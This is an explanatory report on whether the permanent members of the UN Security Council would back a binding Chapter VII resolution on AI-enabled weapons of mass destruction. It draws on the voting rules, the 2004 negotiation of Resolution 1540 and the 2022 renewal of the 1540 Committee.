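# Whether the permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree to a binding resolution on AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

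## What a binding Security Council resolution is and how one passes

The members of the United Nations have given the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and any one of them can defeat a draft resolution by voting against it. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), away from terrorists, smugglers and others who act for no government. Such people might now be able to get some of the expertise they lack from artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the permanent five would accept a comparable resolution on AI depends largely on their interests, but also on the Council's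 rules on what it can order and how much agreement an order needs.

### The power to bind

The Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. In Article 25, the member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, a Council decision binds every UN member, including states that had no seat on the Council when it voted.

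Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council its coercive powers. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, breaches it or amounts to aggression, and then recommends or decides what to do about it. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, and Article 42 covers military action. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that the Council must make the Article 39 determination before it takes enforcement measures. A resolution adopted under these powers is called a Chapter VII resolution, and it can impose binding duties on all states without punishing any of them. Resolution 1540, for example, invokes Chapter VII but names no offending country and imposes no sanctions.

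The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that the power to define one is therefore inseparable in practice from the interests of the five states with a veto. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, similarly describes such findings as political rather than strictly legal. The Council has used this latitude to address much more than wars between states. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it went less far on COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase that echoes the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

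Security Council Report also notes that lawyers widely read the Charter as neutral between technologies, because its rules depend on effects, not on the means that produce them. So nothing in the text stops the Council from finding that a use of AI threatens the peace, but it has little past practice to build on. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the questions that remain underdeveloped. A draft confined to WMD might avoid this difficulty. The Council affirmed in 2004 that the proliferation of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security, and a new text could rest on that finding without describing AI itself as a threat.

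Citing Chapter VII is the clearest way to make a resolution binding, but it is not the only one. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion on Namibia, the UN's principal court, the International Court of Justice, found nothing in the Charter that limits Article 25 to enforcement action under Chapter VII. It held that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and any other circumstances that help establish its legal effect. The Council had declared South Africa's presence in Namibia, which it was occupying, illegal, and the Court concluded by eleven votes to four that UN members had a duty to recognise that illegality.

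Whether a paragraph is binding therefore depends largely on its verb. In Resolution 1540, the core duties follow the word "decides". The paragraphs on promoting treaties, holding dialogue and informing industry follow "calls upon", which only urges states to act. A government that dislikes a duty can ask the drafters to soften the verb before it considers voting against the whole resolution.

### Nine votes and no veto

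Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions need nine votes out of fifteen, from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. If a permanent member votes against a draft on a substantive matter, the draft fails, even with fourteen votes in favour. All five have used the veto, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*.

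To veto a resolution, a permanent member has to vote against it. An abstention does not block adoption, although "concurring votes", read literally, would seem to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. South Africa argued for the literal reading in the Namibia case, contending that the Council's request for an opinion from the International Court of Justice was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument because the Council's presidents and members had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and the UN's members had generally accepted the practice.

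A resolution can pass even if most of the permanent members abstain. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, which had last happened in 1973, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that accompanies a standard handbook on the Council. The permanent five would therefore not all have to want a binding resolution on AI. Each would only have to find the text tolerable enough that a veto was not worth the political damage. A government that abstains still takes on the same duties as one that votes in favour, because Article 25 of the UN Charter applies to every UN member.

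Even if all five permanent members vote in favour, a draft needs votes from at least four of the ten elected members, and any seven Council members can defeat it by abstaining or voting against. If four permanent members abstain, as in 2020, at least eight elected members have to vote in favour.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not from decisions under Chapter VII. A permanent member could still vote on a Chapter VII resolution that affected its own AI companies, and could veto it.

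### Why a veto cannot keep a subject off the agenda

The early Council often argued about which questions were procedural, and sometimes held a preliminary vote to decide. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), members gradually came to accept that adding an item to the agenda, convening a meeting and inviting a speaker are all procedural. Each of these needs only nine votes, and permanent members cannot veto them.

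Nine votes can still be hard to get. Of twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine votes. Supporters sometimes got nine or more governments to back a joint letter to the Council's president, so they knew the result before the vote. Usually there is no vote, because members settle the agenda by consensus in private consultations.

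*Aware but Unwired* says that a new agenda item or a dedicated subsidiary body for AI would require a degree of consensus that the permanent members do not now have. Legally, an agenda item requires no such consensus, and in 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the Council treat the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural too. The claim makes better sense as a political judgement, because a body that the major powers oppose would have little to work with, even if nine members could vote to create it.

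The Security Council has no separate agenda item for AI. Members have often raised technology under the broad heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", usually on the initiative of the country holding the Council presidency, which rotates monthly and lets its holder convene meetings on subjects it chooses. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France used its presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026 on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. Such meetings are easier to arrange than a resolution is to pass, so even a series of them is weak evidence that a resolution is near.

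### Resolutions, presidential statements and press statements

The Council also issues statements that are not resolutions, and headlines about what it has "agreed" often refer to these. A presidential statement needs the approval of all fifteen members, and the president reads it out in a public meeting. A press statement also needs the consent of all fifteen, but the president reads it to journalists, and it carries a notice that it is not an official record. The United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* describes these procedures.

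Presidential statements are in one respect harder to obtain than resolutions. They need consensus and nobody can abstain, so any of the fifteen members, permanent or elected, can hold up the text. Governments accept them more readily because the statements commit them to less, but even non-binding language on technology can take some bargaining. In September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and members had held tense talks over how it should refer to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of 11 September.

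Sievers and Daws, who wrote the handbook on Council procedure, argue in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016) that the legal force of a Council decision depends on its content, not its format. They list statements in which the Council "demands" that armed groups such as Boko Haram stop fighting. They also acknowledge that the Council puts most of its mandatory provisions in resolutions, because governments widely regard these as more authoritative. A presidential statement could in theory impose a duty, but the statements members ordinarily issue do not bind states in the way a Chapter VII decision does, and states have little reason to expect the Council to use one to place a new, general obligation on all governments.

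Press statements are often a fallback. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012) describes members keeping the substance of a text and issuing it to the press when they could not agree on a formal version. Later resolutions can still draw on these statements. In March 2000, opposition from some members reduced a planned presidential statement on women, peace and security to a press statement. Later that year, the Council referred to it in Resolution 1325 and repeated one of its recommendations.

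A joint statement by a group of members represents the views of their governments, not the Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses one such statement, on AI and international security, which Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

In Resolution 1540, the Council found that the spread of WMD and their means of delivery threatens international peace and security, which, as Chatham House explains in a briefing paper, enabled it to use Chapter VII and set binding rules. States must not give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, move or use these weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of this, and that cover attempts, accomplices and financing. They must account for the weapons and related materials, guard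 them physically, police borders against smuggling, and control exports, with penalties for violations. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that does not act under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all its members, to follow how states carry out the resolution, and asked each state for a first report within six months. The resolution does not alter states' rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties.

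### What a comparable order on AI would cover

AI-enabled WMD risk is the risk that AI systems help someone acquire, make or use a weapon of mass destruction. Security Council Report's 2026 study says AI may lower the cost of a biological weapon and the expertise it requires, and may help people obtain relevant materials and information. France argued at the September 2026 briefing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

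Resolution 1540 already covers some of this. Its prohibitions apply whatever tools a non-state actor uses, so they cover a group that designs a toxin with a chatbot's help just as they cover one that uses a textbook. The resolution does much less to control the chatbot itself. Its controls on "related materials" extend to technology, but only if relevant treaties and arrangements cover it or a state has put it on its national control list. An AI model that meets neither condition falls outside the definition. A new resolution would presumably fill that gap by requiring states to control AI systems themselves, for instance by making developers prevent their models from giving serious help with such weapons. Because Article 25 binds UN members and not companies, governments would have to impose these requirements on developers through national law.

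An order on this model would leave out much of what people have in mind when they talk about AI and weapons. It would not limit states' arsenals or restrict how a government's own laboratories use AI, because scientists working under a state's lawful authority are not non-state actors. It also would not keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Secretary-General António Guterres called using AI in those systems a recipe for catastrophe when he addressed the Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

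Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, would also fall outside it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments have mostly discussed these weapons in Geneva under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and since 2025 in the General Assembly as well. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of 24 November reports that about 100 countries pushed unsuccessfully in Geneva that month for negotiations on a binding instrument. Limits on autonomous weapons would constrain national armed forces, so that failure reveals little about how the same governments would treat an order modelled on Resolution 1540, which would be aimed at terrorists and would not constrain those forces.

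A search of news reports on 6 December 2026 found debates, briefings and statements, but no draft resolution on AI and WMD. The search did not cover the UN's own document lists, and the press could easily miss a text that diplomats were circulating privately. The most recent activity it found was modest. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, and the Council held an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change on 24 November. At the debate, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and separately for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

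## How Resolution 1540 won unanimous support in 2004

There is no known draft resolution on AI, so the best evidence of what the permanent five would accept is the text of Resolution 1540, which they accepted in April 2004. All fifteen Council members voted for it seven months after the American president proposed it, and the permanent members spent most of those months bargaining with one another. Successive drafts and the Council's records show which words delayed agreement and what each government got in return for its vote.

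### The precedent of September 2001

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to cut off money and other support to terrorists. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, explains that the Council had set up war crimes tribunals and administered territories during the 1990s, but always in connection with a conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373 imposed general duties on all states with no such link. A committee monitored how governments carried it out, so diplomats who wanted a similar resolution on WMD had a model for both the duties and the monitoring.

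As Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Resolution 1373 drew on a recent treaty against the financing of terrorism. This gave it some of the legitimacy of a negotiated agreement. Resolution 1540 lacked that advantage because no such treaty covered terrorists and WMD. Governments had been negotiating one on nuclear terrorism in the General Assembly, but the talks had stalled and would take seven years in all.

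Britain had an early version of the idea, and in early 2003 it circulated an unofficial paper within the European Union that drew lessons from the counter-terrorism committee. EU governments discussed a "Counter-Proliferation Committee". On 23 September 2003 President George W. Bush called in the General Assembly for a Security Council resolution requiring all states to criminalize proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years.

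Three events then made the danger more concrete. In October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, was found to be carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 19 December Libya renounced its WMD programmes. In February 2004 A.Q. Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's bomb, confessed to passing nuclear technology abroad, and investigators had traced the ship's cargo to his network. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* attributes the Council's action to the Khan revelations and the attacks of September 2001. But Bush made his proposal before any of the three events, so they may have made it harder to oppose, but they do not explain why he made it.

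### China and the word "interdict"

The permanent five negotiated the text before formally showing it to anyone else. Datan dates the first draft to October 2003, while Arms Control Today's *U.S. Circulates Draft UN Resolution to Prevent Proliferation* reports that it circulated in December and that American officials saw little progress at first. There was talk of separate American and Russian texts and of a consolidated one, and new drafts sometimes appeared every three or four days. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*, a US official later recalled that every government had objected to something at some point.

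China was the hardest of the five permanent members to persuade. A paragraph in the December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to the spread of WMD. In May 2003 the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose coalition of countries that agreed to intercept such shipments at sea, in the air and on land. China doubted that stopping ships in this way was legal, and the draft would have given the practice the Council's approval. The word "interdict" stayed in the drafts through February but was gone by 24 March. China agreed only after the word was removed, and was the last of the five to do so.

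The Chinese ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed the deal in public a month later. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records him telling the open debate that a reference to interdiction "was deleted at the request of the Chinese delegation". When reporters asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether Washington had dropped the word in exchange for China's acceptance, he asked for other questions, according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004).

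The interdiction clause would not have required states to stop ships. It began with "calls upon" rather than "decides", and it applied only as far as national and international law allowed. China still held out over it, possibly in part because by January the drafters had extended the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to every operative paragraph. That would have put the request to interdict under the part of the Charter that allows military action. The episode suggests that a weaker verb may not satisfy a permanent member if the text still endorses a practice it opposes.

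The deletion was a smaller concession by the United States than it appears. The new wording called on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", which Arms Control Today described as a vaguer version of the same idea. Negroponte stressed that nothing in the draft stopped the interceptions, which the participating countries carried out under existing law. The coalition continued without the Council's endorsement. The United States also got all three measures Bush had asked for, as binding obligations.

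### Why Russia and France co-sponsored

Seven Council members sponsored the final draft: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China voted for it but did not sponsor it.

Russia's representative said his country was one of the resolution's initiators. He called terrorism perhaps the primary threat of the time and listed Moscow among the cities terrorists had attacked. Russia therefore had its own reasons to want a black market in WMD shut down. It also obtained assurances that the resolution would not displace existing treaties or hinder peaceful scientific cooperation, and it welcomed the new committee as a way to keep the Council in charge of oversight.

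France's reasons had more to do with the Council's authority. After the vote, its ambassador, Jean-Marc de La Sablière, called unanimity a strong signal in favour of "effective multilateralism". In the open debate he had rejected any coercion that the Council had not authorised, and he presented the committee as a safeguard against such coercion. He said the committee would decide unanimously and that this was the best guarantee of "dispassionate implementation", according to the record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

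The war in Iraq helps to explain why this mattered. In 2003, the United States and Britain had argued that Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave them a sufficient basis for invading, and other Council members had disagreed. Datan finds it politically infeasible but theoretically possible for a government to use Resolution 1540 in the same way. Russia and France probably saw an advantage in handling WMD terrorism through the Council, where they held vetoes, instead of leaving it to US-led coalitions. Neither government said so in the debates, but both insisted on the Council's continuing role.

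Britain got a committee much like the one it had suggested in the EU. The United States at first resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee's final form only two weeks before the vote.

### What the elected members changed

On 24 March the United States and Britain submitted the draft to the full Council. A week later, Deen (2004), in *Nations, NGOs Resist US-UK Arms Resolution*, reported that most of the ten elected members and a coalition of peace groups and activists from 85 countries were resisting it. They objected in part because the five permanent members had written it behind closed doors. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland, none of which then had a seat, asked for an open debate. The Council held it on 22 April, and UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004) reported about 50 speakers.

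The sponsors revised the draft three times. These are the main differences between the text that the five had agreed and the one that the Council adopted:

| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Text adopted on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| State support for non-state actors | "Calls upon" states to refrain | "Decides" that states shall refrain |
| National laws | States must adopt effective laws | Same duty, "in accordance with their national procedures" |
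| WMD treaties | Important for all states to adopt and implement | Important for the states that are parties to implement |
| Disarmament | No reference | References in the preamble only |
| Past conduct | No reference | The word "henceforth" directs the text to the future |
| Life of the committee | Up to six months | Up to two years |
| First national reports | Within 90 days | Within six months |

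Most of these changes reassured governments, but one tightened the resolution by making the ban on helping non-state actors binding. Extending the committee's term also strengthened the follow-up, although several governments wanted the extension mainly to give states time to write laws and to ensure they were treated fairly.

The most widespread complaint was that the draft left out disarmament. Germany, Brazil, Algeria, South Africa and many others argued that the surest way to keep these weapons from terrorists was for states to give up their own. The sponsors agreed to add two passages on disarmament to the preamble, which imposes no duties. Britain's representative, Adam Thomson, warned in the open debate that adding too many other issues would "risk deadlock". Datan suspects that the drafters had left disarmament out so that they could concede it later. References to disarmament were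 standard in texts on proliferation, so the sponsors must have expected the demand.

On enforcement, the elected members received assurances more than changes to the text. Brazil argued that Article 25 made Chapter VII unnecessary, but offered to accept Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs only. Chile supported Chapter VII but wanted the text to state that it authorised no enforcement action. The sponsors kept the whole resolution under Chapter VII. Thomson said in the debate that any enforcement would require a new Council decision, and Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, repeated after the vote that the resolution did not provide for unilateral measures.

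American officials took a harder line with reporters. On 25 March a spokesman at the US mission confirmed that a government that failed to comply might face threats of sanctions or military force. On 29 April, the day after the vote, a US official called the resolution "the toughest mandate" the United Nations could give, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*. These statements are compatible with the assurances, because the Council could impose sanctions later. But any permanent member could veto that decision, so the five faced little risk of enforcement against themselves.

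### The charge that the Council was legislating for the world

Many governments disliked being bound by rules they had not negotiated, and Marschik found that Resolution 1540 provoked much stronger reactions than Resolution 1373 had.

India's ambassador accused the Council of assuming ever wider powers to legislate, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". He said India would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament, or duties from treaties it had not signed. Pakistan questioned whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws to member states, and doubted that five nuclear powers with vetoes should oversee efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa objected that the draft had no list of controlled items and might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, because many of the materials have civilian uses.

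The sponsors' main answer was that the threat was too urgent to wait for a treaty. Thomson cited al-Qaeda's training in poisons, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo metro and the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. The stalled talks on nuclear terrorism gave this argument some force. Singapore, which was not on the Council, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiating one could take years.

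France added that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. The resolution does allow states some choice, since it leaves terms such as "appropriate" and "effective" undefined. But France's point did not fully answer the objection, because every state still had to pass laws that its parliament might not have wanted. Spain, a sponsor of the resolution, acknowledged that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and concluded that it should preferably do so by consensus.

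Several critics accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the lack of binding rules and the gravity of the threat justified acting this once. The Philippines, which became a sponsor, had opened the debate by insisting that "those who are bound should be heard". New Zealand called the resolution a stopgap and wanted work on a treaty to start at once. Because these governments had not accepted that the Council has a general power to make law, a sponsor of a similar resolution on AI would have to argue urgency again.

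### How Pakistan came to vote yes

Pakistan had the most to fear from the draft. Khan's confession had exposed a smuggling ring run from its territory, and Pakistan had nuclear weapons but had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only the permanent five as nuclear-weapon states. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the open debate that the threat from non-state actors might be real but was not imminent. He feared that Chapter VII, combined with a phrase about combating threats "by all means", could justify using force, and that the committee might harass countries for not joining the NPT.

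By 28 April the sponsors had met several of these concerns, and Akram listed the changes when he explained his vote. They had limited the passages on treaties to states that had joined those treaties, so the resolution put no pressure on Pakistan to sign the NPT. At Pakistan's request, they had grouped the binding paragraphs to make clear where the legal duties ended. They had also added the word "henceforth", which Akram took to mean that the resolution covered only events after its adoption. Arms Control Today links this addition to Pakistan's wish to shield itself from further demands over Khan.

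Pakistan did not get every change it wanted, and the resolution kept its reference to Chapter VII, the committee and the words "by all means". Akram added a reservation that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear facilities and would continue developing its nuclear weapons and missiles.

Dawn's *UN asks states to restrict WMDs* (2004) describes Pakistan as the last holdout, but the sponsors did not need its vote. They held seven of the nine votes required, China had agreed to the text, and Germany and Chile supported it. Pakistan had no veto and was unlikely to find enough votes to defeat the draft. The sponsors wanted unanimity because the resolution would work through national laws, which governments had to be willing to pass, and a vote against it by the country at the centre of the Khan affair would have been an awkward start. They were also short of time, because American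 officials wanted the vote before Pakistan took over the Council presidency from Germany in May.

Khan's exposure helped to promote the resolution, but its rule on non-state actors might not have covered his network. Datan notes that the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state, and that these ties deliberately blurred who had authorised what, so it is unclear whether Khan counted as a non-state actor. Because the resolution focused on non-state actors, Pakistan could vote for it without admitting any responsibility as a state.

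### Which conditions made agreement possible

Resolution 1540 passed under six notable conditions: a recent shock, a culprit outside the permanent five, an influential sponsor, little added burden for the five, the exemption of their arsenals, and weak enforcement. One successful vote is not enough to prove that any of these was necessary, but comparing it with drafts that stalled and earlier efforts that produced much less helps show which ones mattered.

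Resolution 1540 probably would not have passed without the shock of the September 2001 attacks. The heads of government of the Council's members had declared the spread of WMD a threat to peace in January 1992, but no binding order on non-state actors followed, even after a religious sect used sarin in Tokyo in 1995. The 2001 attacks involved no WMD, but they struck the Council's most powerful member and led to Resolution 1373, which made it conceivable for the Council to give a general order to all states. The Khan affair looks less important, because drafts written in the weeks after Khan's confession still contained the word "interdict", and China agreed only once it was removed.

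Al-Qaeda, Libya and Khan were convenient targets because none of them had a veto, but it is less clear that the targets had to be outside the five permanent members. Singapore reminded the open debate that in 2003 Thai police had seized radioactive caesium reportedly smuggled out of Russia, and Russia still sponsored the resolution. The five may have needed a text that accused none of them, and Resolution 1540 accuses nobody. Even Pakistan could support it once it applied only to future activity. No one proposed wording that blamed a permanent member's own officials or companies, so the negotiation cannot show how such a member would have reacted.

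Strong American backing seems to have been necessary for a binding resolution. The General Assembly had adopted Indian resolutions with much the same aim by consensus in 2002 and 2003, but they imposed no binding duties. Britain had also raised the idea in Europe before Bush's speech. The binding version appeared once the United States took it up. American backing was not sufficient, however, since Washington had to drop interdiction and accept a committee it had not wanted.

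Resolution 1540 placed few new burdens on the five permanent members. Of the explanations for the unanimous vote, this one has the strongest evidence, because the same governments responded to different drafts. The five already had most of the required laws and controls, and Thomson said in the debate that states with strong systems might not need to do anything more. These duties caused them little visible trouble. The draft's interdiction clause, however, threatened to deprive China of a legal argument against having ships stopped and searched, and China withheld its agreement until the clause changed. A binding resolution on AI would lack this advantage if it required a permanent member to impose controls it had not already chosen to adopt.

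Exempting the permanent members' arsenals was almost certainly necessary for unanimous support, although the sponsors never let the question come to a vote. Every known draft was about non-state actors, and the five kept disarmament out of the operative paragraphs despite pressure from much of the UN's membership. Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, stressed after the vote that the resolution's duties applied to permanent members too. They therefore had to guard their materials and control exports, but did not have to give up any weapons.

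The permanent members could accept a strong legal form. The resolution stayed under Chapter VII despite objections, and nobody disputed that its core duties were binding. But neither the permanent nor the elected members would accept a text that let one government punish another without returning to the Council. The lack of automatic enforcement therefore seems to have been necessary, both for China's agreement and for unanimity. However, Shirazyan's *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, which draws on 52 interviews, concludes that the early efforts to win legitimacy for the resolution later limited the committee's ability to manage how states carried it out.

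A seventh condition was that the negotiators of 2004 already had terms for the things they wanted to control. Governments had spent decades writing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and suppliers of sensitive technology had drawn up detailed lists. The drafters could define "related materials" in a footnote by referring to these treaties and lists, and they specified that the definition applied only to this resolution. South Africa still found the definition too vague to apply. The drafters of a binding resolution on AI would have no comparable treaties and lists to refer to, and would have to decide during the negotiation which models and capabilities it covered.

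## Why the 1540 Committee was renewed unanimously in 2022

On 30 November 2022, nine months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council extended the mandate of the 1540 Committee by ten years. *Security Council resolution 2633* (2022), the Council's voting record for Resolution 2663 (the title misprints the number), lists fifteen votes in favour, none against and no abstentions. The permanent five were much further apart than in 2004, and four weeks earlier they had split over a Russian draft resolution on biological weapons. The renewal therefore suggests that they can still agree on keeping WMD from non-state actors, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they agreed to.

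### Earlier renewals and a delayed review

The Council first gave the committee a two-year mandate. Later renewals included one for three years in April 2008 and one for ten years in April 2011. In the 2011 resolution, the Council also asked for two comprehensive reviews of how states were carrying out Resolution 1540, one after five years and one before the mandate expired in 2021. After the first review, the Council adopted Resolution 2325 in December 2016, which encouraged states to write voluntary action plans and name contact officials, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2022) recounts.

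The committee postponed its second comprehensive review, due in 2020, because of COVID-19. In such a review, governments, international organisations, companies and academics comment at open meetings, and the committee then agrees on recommendations for its next mandate. Without the review, the Council had little basis for a new long-term mandate, so in April 2021 it unanimously adopted a ten-month extension. Even this took hard bargaining, with proposals ranging from eight to twenty-four months.

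Besides the pandemic, the committee had to contend with a rift among the permanent five. *1540 Committee* (Sánchez Kiesslich, 2023) is an account by a diplomat at the UN mission of Mexico, which chaired the committee in 2021 and 2022. The permanent five had been used to settling the committee's business among themselves and leaving the ten elected members to endorse the result. At the start of 2021 that dialogue broke down. The five could not agree on the annual work programme and reluctantly turned to the elected members for help. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a year later made the rift worse.

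By February 2022 the review was still unfinished, and Mexico proposed another short extension, to 30 November. Mexico wanted the deadline to come before its own Council term ended in December. The UN Security Council's official record, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2022), shows that all fifteen members voted in favour on 25 February, the day after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began.

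Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, was presiding over the Council that month, and he complained after the vote that the extension was too short. Russia had wanted to negotiate a long-term mandate before holding the review. The United States and most other members wanted the review first, so that it could inform the mandate. Russia may have preferred to negotiate the mandate first because other governments would then have had fewer new recommendations to build on. Nebenzia asked that the future mandate use only elements of earlier resolutions.

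### What Russia and the Western members each resisted

The committee finally held its open meetings from 31 May to 2 June 2022. It then needed more than fifteen informal consultations to agree on a report, and the recommendations were fairly general. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes an official sent from Moscow who was particularly active in trying to weaken the text. Members disagreed over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, what to do about proliferation financing, how closely to work with the Council's counter-terrorism committees, and whether to consider gender.

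Mexico drafted the resolution while these talks continued. It circulated a first version on 14 November and revised it three times. The hardest dispute was over the committee's Group of Experts, nine specialists who analyse national reports and attend workshops. The experts need the committee's approval for their proposed activities, and any one member can block it. At the open meetings the United States had called such limits "self-defeating constraints" that no other Council body faced. The United States, Britain, France and several elected members supported an annex that would set out the experts' role.

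Russia wanted the experts to work under the committee's strict direction. In February Nebenzia had said the committee should not become "an invigilator, controller or judge" or gain powers to interfere in states' internal affairs. China and India also preferred to address the experts' role in the committee's internal rules, so the annex divided the Council more widely than later complaints about Russia suggest.

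On 28 November Mexico put its fourth draft through a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia objected to the annex and to a paragraph on women's full, equal and meaningful participation in the committee's work. Mexico replaced the annex with a requirement that the committee review its guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023. It also softened "urging" to "encouraging" in the paragraph on women.

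That was not enough for Russia, which submitted a rival draft renewing the committee for ten years and changing nothing else. Most members had spent months on the review and would not accept a text that ignored it or dropped the reference to women. Sánchez Kiesslich saw the rival draft as in effect an attempt to veto Mexico's. A quick count showed that Russia's draft would not get enough votes. If Russia then vetoed Mexico's, the committee's mandate would lapse. With less than a day left, Mexico moved the paragraph on women to the preamble, where it carries less weight, and Russia withdrew its draft.

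The Western members avoided the bare renewal and tighter limits on the experts that they had resisted, but got few of the improvements they wanted. After the vote, the British and American representatives each blamed "one Council member" for blocking stronger measures, and Britain mentioned proliferation finance in particular. China's representative, Geng Shuang, was more concerned that non-proliferation should not restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) summarises these statements and confirms that the Council acted under Chapter VII.

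### The vote on biological laboratories

Russia's other draft that month directly accused a permanent member, the United States, along with Ukraine, of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention through their work in Ukrainian laboratories. The treaty's members had discussed the charge in Geneva in September 2022 without settling it. Russia then became the first government to invoke Article VI, which lets a treaty member take a complaint to the Security Council and commits all treaty members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

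The draft would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members and given it until 30 November to report. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), shows that on 2 November China and Russia voted in favour, France, Britain and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

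Several elected members said they might support an investigation in another case. Mexico did not object in principle to the Council taking up such a complaint, but it had seen no credible evidence, thought 28 days far too short, and argued that Russia, as a party to the war, should not sit on the commission. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent. China supported an inquiry without endorsing the charge, saying that Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva and that a fair investigation could resolve them.

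The same fifteen governments cast both votes in the same month, so the war alone cannot explain why one draft failed and the other passed. Russia's draft accused a permanent member, but it also came from the complainant, would have started a new investigation, and relied on evidence that most members found weak. The two votes therefore don't prove that the permanent five can agree on WMD as long as a text accuses none of them, though that conclusion would fit the experience of 2004. A well-supported accusation against a permanent member might have won nine votes, but it would then almost certainly have been vetoed.

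### A shared interest or an inexpensive vote

The renewal may show that the permanent five still share an interest in denying WMD to terrorists, however hostile they are to each other. Russia's conduct gives this some support. Even its rival draft would have kept the committee for ten years, and in February it had asked for a longer mandate than the one on offer. After its complaint about the laboratories failed on 2 November, Russia could have made its vote on the committee conditional on a concession over Ukraine, but neither Sánchez Kiesslich nor Security Council Report mentions any such attempt. The disputes they describe were about the committee itself.

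Alternatively, the five permanent members may have agreed because renewing an existing body required little of them. The duties in Resolution 1540 have no expiry date and would have remained in force if the committee had lapsed, so the vote added no major obligation for any government. The members were mainly deciding whether to go on monitoring those duties and helping states to meet them. They also knew that all fifteen members must approve the committee's decisions, so any government could vote for the renewal in November and later block a plan it disliked.

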